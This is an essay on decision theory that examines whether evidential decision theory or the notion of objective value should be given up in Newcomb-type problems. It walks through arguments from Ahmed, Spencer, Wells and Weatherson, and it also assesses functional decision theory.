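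MaxRat also satisfies that restricted principle, at least when there are two options and objective value is actual value. If an agent gives some credence to each option and is certain that a is better than b, she stays certain of this whichever option she supposes she chooses. R(a, b) is then positive and R(b, a) is negative, so MaxRat requires a. Spencer's own theory also satisfies the principle, because it always requires an option that is certain to be uniquely best. Gallow and Spencer disagree about what an agent may do when she knows which option is best without being certain of it, but neither defends a theory that forbids two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, as EDT does.

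## Should evidential decision theory or objective value give way?

Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to give up. They don't say who favours which in the abstract of *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable*, but their other writings make it fairly clear. Spencer is convinced that an agent in Newcomb's problem must take both boxes, so he rejects evidential decision theory (EDT) and keeps actual value. Ahmed writes in *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021) that EDT "gets choice right", so by elimination he is the one inclined to give up objective values.

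The remarks about objective value that open Ahmed's book concern a different kind of value, so they aren't the direct confirmation they might appear to be. He contrasts what a particular person wants with the "real" value that Plato believed in and with more mundane examples such as price. He argues that only wants matter for decisions, since a thirsty person wouldn't care that diamonds cost more than water. Actual value already allows for this, because it is based on the agent's own utilities. It is objective only in the sense that it doesn't depend on what she believes. Someone could agree with Ahmed about diamonds and still think that one of two cups of water is in fact the better choice, because the other is poisoned.

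His way of stating EDT better shows why an evidentialist might do without objective values. He writes that the theory's advice is "Do what you most want to learn that you will do", and he calls V "news value". How good a piece of news is depends on what one doesn't yet know. An omniscient adviser already knows which option the agent will choose, so her credence in every other option is zero, and V is undefined for those options. So if an option's value is its news value, the options can't be ranked in light of all the facts.

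This fits Schwarz's argument that only a causal conception of value can take account of all the facts. He sees that as a reason to evaluate options causally, but an evidentialist could conclude instead that options have no objective values.

### What goes if objective values go

Giving up objective values does not affect the formula for V. Causal decision theorists often write the formula in terms of dependency hypotheses, but Wells notes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that evidentialists don't define V that way, because those hypotheses are explicitly causal. Evidentialists can average over possible worlds instead and get the same results, so they still have everything they need to make a choice.

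An evidentialist who rejects objective value loses a way of assessing choices. In Boxes like Miners, where the agent sensibly takes the middle box with $9, she can still say that the right-hand box holds $10 and that the agent would have left with $10 by taking it. But she can't say that this made the right-hand box the best option given the actual facts, because she denies that options have an objective ranking.

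Giving up objective values would be a serious loss for objective consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever would in fact have the best outcome. Their theory would have nothing to apply to. Schwarz thinks other moral theories would suffer too, since almost every sensible one can be rewritten in consequentialist form. A theory that forbids breaking promises, for instance, can count outcomes in which the agent has broken one as worse. He concludes that anyone who finds the objective moral "ought" coherent probably shouldn't recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Not everyone would mind losing this "ought", however, and Spencer acknowledges that the distinction between objective and rational permission is "not entirely uncontroversial".

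Ordinary talk about mistakes and regret is also at risk. Suppose the agent takes the middle box and then sees the $10 in the right-hand one. She might say, "I picked the wrong box," without meaning that she reasoned badly. An evidentialist can try to make sense of this by saying that the right-hand box would have had the highest V-value if she had known then what she knows now.

That works well enough here, but it causes trouble in Newcomb's problem. If someone takes one box and finds the million, she picked the wrong option by the same test, since taking both would have had a V-value of $1,001,000 if she had known what was in the box. The same is true if she finds it empty. So she can be certain before choosing that taking one box will be a mistake by this test. The evidentialist has to say that this should not affect her choice, even though she can predict it. Her position is consistent,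 but it requires her to give up more than a philosophical term.

### If evidentialists are wrong, why are they rich?

The best-known objection to giving up EDT is that its followers reliably leave Newcomb's problem rich, as *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) notes. David Lewis called it "Why ain'cha rich?" According to Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Ahmed and Huw Price argued in 2012 that taking one box is rational if everyone knows that it does better on average.

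Wells replies that the two groups don't have the same opportunities. He imagines a version of the problem where the million depends on whether an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer only because of her eyes. She leaves $1,000 behind each time, and even by EDT she should take both boxes if she knows her own eye colour. Wells thinks that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are like Blue, because the predictor rewards them for some feature of their brains and not for choosing well.

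This reply relies on objective value, because saying that someone with a million in front of her could have done better by taking both boxes means comparing the actual values of her options. Spencer can say this, but an evidentialist who has given up objective values has no reason to accept it as a criticism. The evidentialist can also point out that Blue learns nothing new about her eyes from her choice, while a choice in Newcomb's problem is evidence about what is in the box.

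Following EDT might also, in one sense, cause people to be richer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policymaker who can get a whole population to follow one decision theory. If following EDT affects the features that the predictor looks at, it can affect the prediction. In Sjölander's model, a population of evidentialists ends up richer if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual prizes, that threshold is 0.1 percentage points. If the switch has no effect on the prediction, a CDT population ends up richer by $1,000 per person. But a good reason to become an evidentialist before the prediction may not be a good reason to leave the $1,000 behind afterwards.

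Wells also tries to turn the objection against EDT, with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin toss decides whether a box contains a check for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must accept the box, but she can choose whether to take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying is obviously pointless. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and a light gives partial information about the forecast and the contents:

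| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Light on | Light on or off, by coin toss |
| Bill in the box | Light on or off, by coin toss | Light off |

Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent sees that the light is on. If she pays, the predictor must have predicted it, so the box must contain the check, and she gains $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the probability of a check is only 2/3, so the V-value is 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000, or about 2,667. If the light is off, paying has a V-value of about −3,667 and taking the box for free has a V-value of −4,000. So under EDT she should pay whether the light is on or off.

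But before she looks at the light, she hopes that she won't pay, because the V-value of taking the box for free is 1,000 and that of paying is −2,000. Wells therefore offers to let her skip the light for $2,000. If an evidentialist foresees what she would do after looking, she accepts and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, still takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. The predictor has no influence on what is in the box, so the evidentialist can't blame her losses on having had worse opportunities.

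According to Weatherson, Ahmed responds that the comparison is unfair. The evidentialist knows she will follow EDT at the second stage, and the other agent knows she will follow CDT, so they start with different evidence about their own future choices. Weatherson replies that the same is true in the original problem, where someone who expects to take both boxes also expects the opaque one to be empty. If this difference makes a comparison unfair, it also undermines the argument that evidentialists are rational because they are rich.

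To avoid the dispute, Weatherson describes a signalling game in which the agents have the same beliefs when their choices differ. The agent sees how a coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted her strategy tries to guess the result. Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "Down", which nearly guarantees a payoff of 44, while a causal theory that Gallow defends recommends "Up". But always saying "Up" gives the demon no information, and the agent gets 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. Followers of Gallow's theory average 127, compared with 42 for followers of EDT.

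Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is better. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, evidentialists would win more on average, although neither theory's advice would change. The average winnings depend on a number that doesn't affect the choice on which the theories disagree. This is a stronger reply to the wealth objection than Wells's comparison with eye colour, because it doesn't require the evidentialist to accept objective values. She can still defend EDT, but not on the grounds that it makes people rich.

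### Rejecting EDT without accepting CDT

Even if EDT is false, CDT may be false too. Spencer and Wells use a case called the Frustrater to argue against it. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes contain $100 between them, and a reliable predictor has distributed the money so as to frustrate her:

| | A predicted | B predicted | Envelope predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
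| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The contents of the two boxes always add up to $100, so U(A) + U(B) = 100 whatever the agent's credences are. At least one box therefore has a U-value of 50 or more, while the envelope's is 40. For example, if she is 60% confident that the predictor expected A, 30% confident that he expected B and 10% confident that he expected the envelope, then U(A) = 0.3 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 35 and U(B) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 65. So according to CDT, she should take B. With other credences the answer might be A, but it is never the envelope.

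Spencer and Wells judge she is rationally required to take the envelope. They assume she can't choose at random, or that the predictor would punish her for trying. If she takes a box, she should expect it to be empty. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, with his errors split evenly between the other two predictions. The V-value of each box is then 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = 7.5, so EDT gives the answer Spencer and Wells want.

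Defenders of CDT can't blame unequal opportunities here. People who take a box usually do so when the other box holds $100, while people who take the envelope usually do so when neither box holds more than $50. The box-takers have better opportunities and still end up poorer.

The same structure also arises in cases without a predictor. Spencer and Wells describe a commuter who can drive home on one of two highways or take a ferry. She knows that one highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but not which is which. She also thinks that other commuters reason as she does, so if she chooses a highway, it will probably be the congested one.

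Spencer and Wells think U can't guide the agent here because she lacks stable access to it. Whichever option she supposes she will choose, another then has a higher U-value. In Newcomb's problem her access to U is stable, so they can reject CDT without recommending one-boxing. Taking the envelope is also consistent with the certainty principle. The envelope is never the objectively best option, since one of the boxes always holds at least $50, but the agent isn't certain that either particular box is best.

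A related case, the Semi-Frustrater, shows how far Spencer and Wells depart from CDT. An agent presses one of two buttons to receive the contents of the corresponding box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and she gets an extra $5 if she uses her right hand. The predictor tries to put the money in the box she won't choose. He is 90% reliable if she uses her right hand but only 50% reliable if she uses her left. Whichever box she chooses, she would get $5 more by pressing its button with her right hand. But her expected payoff is $15 (0.1 × $105 + 0.9 × $5) if she uses her right hand and $50 if she uses her left. Spencer and Wells judge that she should use her left hand.

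Ahmed and Spencer therefore reject the principle that choosing an option is always irrational when some alternative is certain to be better. They keep the requirement to choose an option that is certain to be better than *every* alternative, at least for agents who have worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. No option in the Semi-Frustrater is certain to be better than every alternative.

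Spencer's own theory, which he calls speculative, is meant to accommodate all these verdicts. On this theory, agents should maximize U when some option does so stably. Otherwise, they should use less detailed hypotheses, which leave out more and more of the recent past, until some option stably has the highest expected value. In the Frustrater, hypotheses that leave out the prediction specify how reliable the predictor is but not what is in each box. The boxes then look nearly worthless, so the envelope has the highest expected value. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes already maximizes U stably, so the agent should take both.

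Spencer justifies this ordering by how much actual value an agent can expect to get from maximizing each quantity. He ran a simulation of 15,000 random decisions, in which U did best and V did worst, at about 96% of U's score. But he scores each quantity by the U-values of the options it recommends, so U was certain to score highest. An evidentialist therefore has no reason to accept this test. The theory does show how someone can reject both EDT and CDT and still give actual value a central role in rational choice.

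### Other theories that recommend one box

Schwarz applies his argument from Newcomb's problem to every theory that recommends taking one box, including timeless decision theory and Wolfgang Spohn's version of CDT. He makes this claim in a single sentence, so it is worth testing on functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of timeless decision theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed.

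An agent following FDT chooses as though she were determining what every instance of her decision procedure does. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, interpret FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of a single act, and counts the rule's logical consequences as well as its physical effects. For example, if two computers run the same program, changing the program's output changes what both computers do. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, so a rule of taking one box makes it likely that the million is there.

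If objective value is actual value, understood causally, Schwarz is right about FDT. The agent is certain that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, and FDT forbids it. But a defender of FDT can instead take an option's objective value to be the value of what would have resulted if the agent's decision procedure had selected it. With a perfect predictor, the agent can then be certain that taking one box is best.

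This resembles the backtracking conception, which failed to rescue EDT in the lottery case. FDT avoids that problem because it tells the agent to take the free $1,000, since yesterday's draw doesn't depend on her decision procedure. So FDT agrees with its own conception of objective value in a case where EDT conflicts with every plausible one. Schwarz's argument shows that FDT conflicts with causal actual value, but not with objective value as such.

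The alternative conception has problems too, because it requires facts about what would have happened if a decision procedure had produced a different output. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody has a formal theory of such facts, so it is unclear how an agent could discover them even in principle.

FDT also leads to a stranger result when the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if he predicts that she will take only that box upon seeing it full, and she sees the million there. According to EDT and CDT, she should take the extra $1,000, but according to FDT, she should leave it. With a 99% reliable predictor, agents who leave the $1,000 whenever they see the second box full can expect $990,010 on average, compared with $11,000 for agents who always take both boxes. But a defender of FDT can say that leaving the $1,000 is objectively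 better for this agent only by letting the contents of a box she is looking at vary with her choice. Here FDT departs further than EDT does from the ordinary idea of the best option as things stand.

MacDermott and colleagues are interested in decision theory partly because other agents can copy or inspect AI systems, which could make situations like Newcomb's problem more common. They don't cite *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, and neither does Sjölander.
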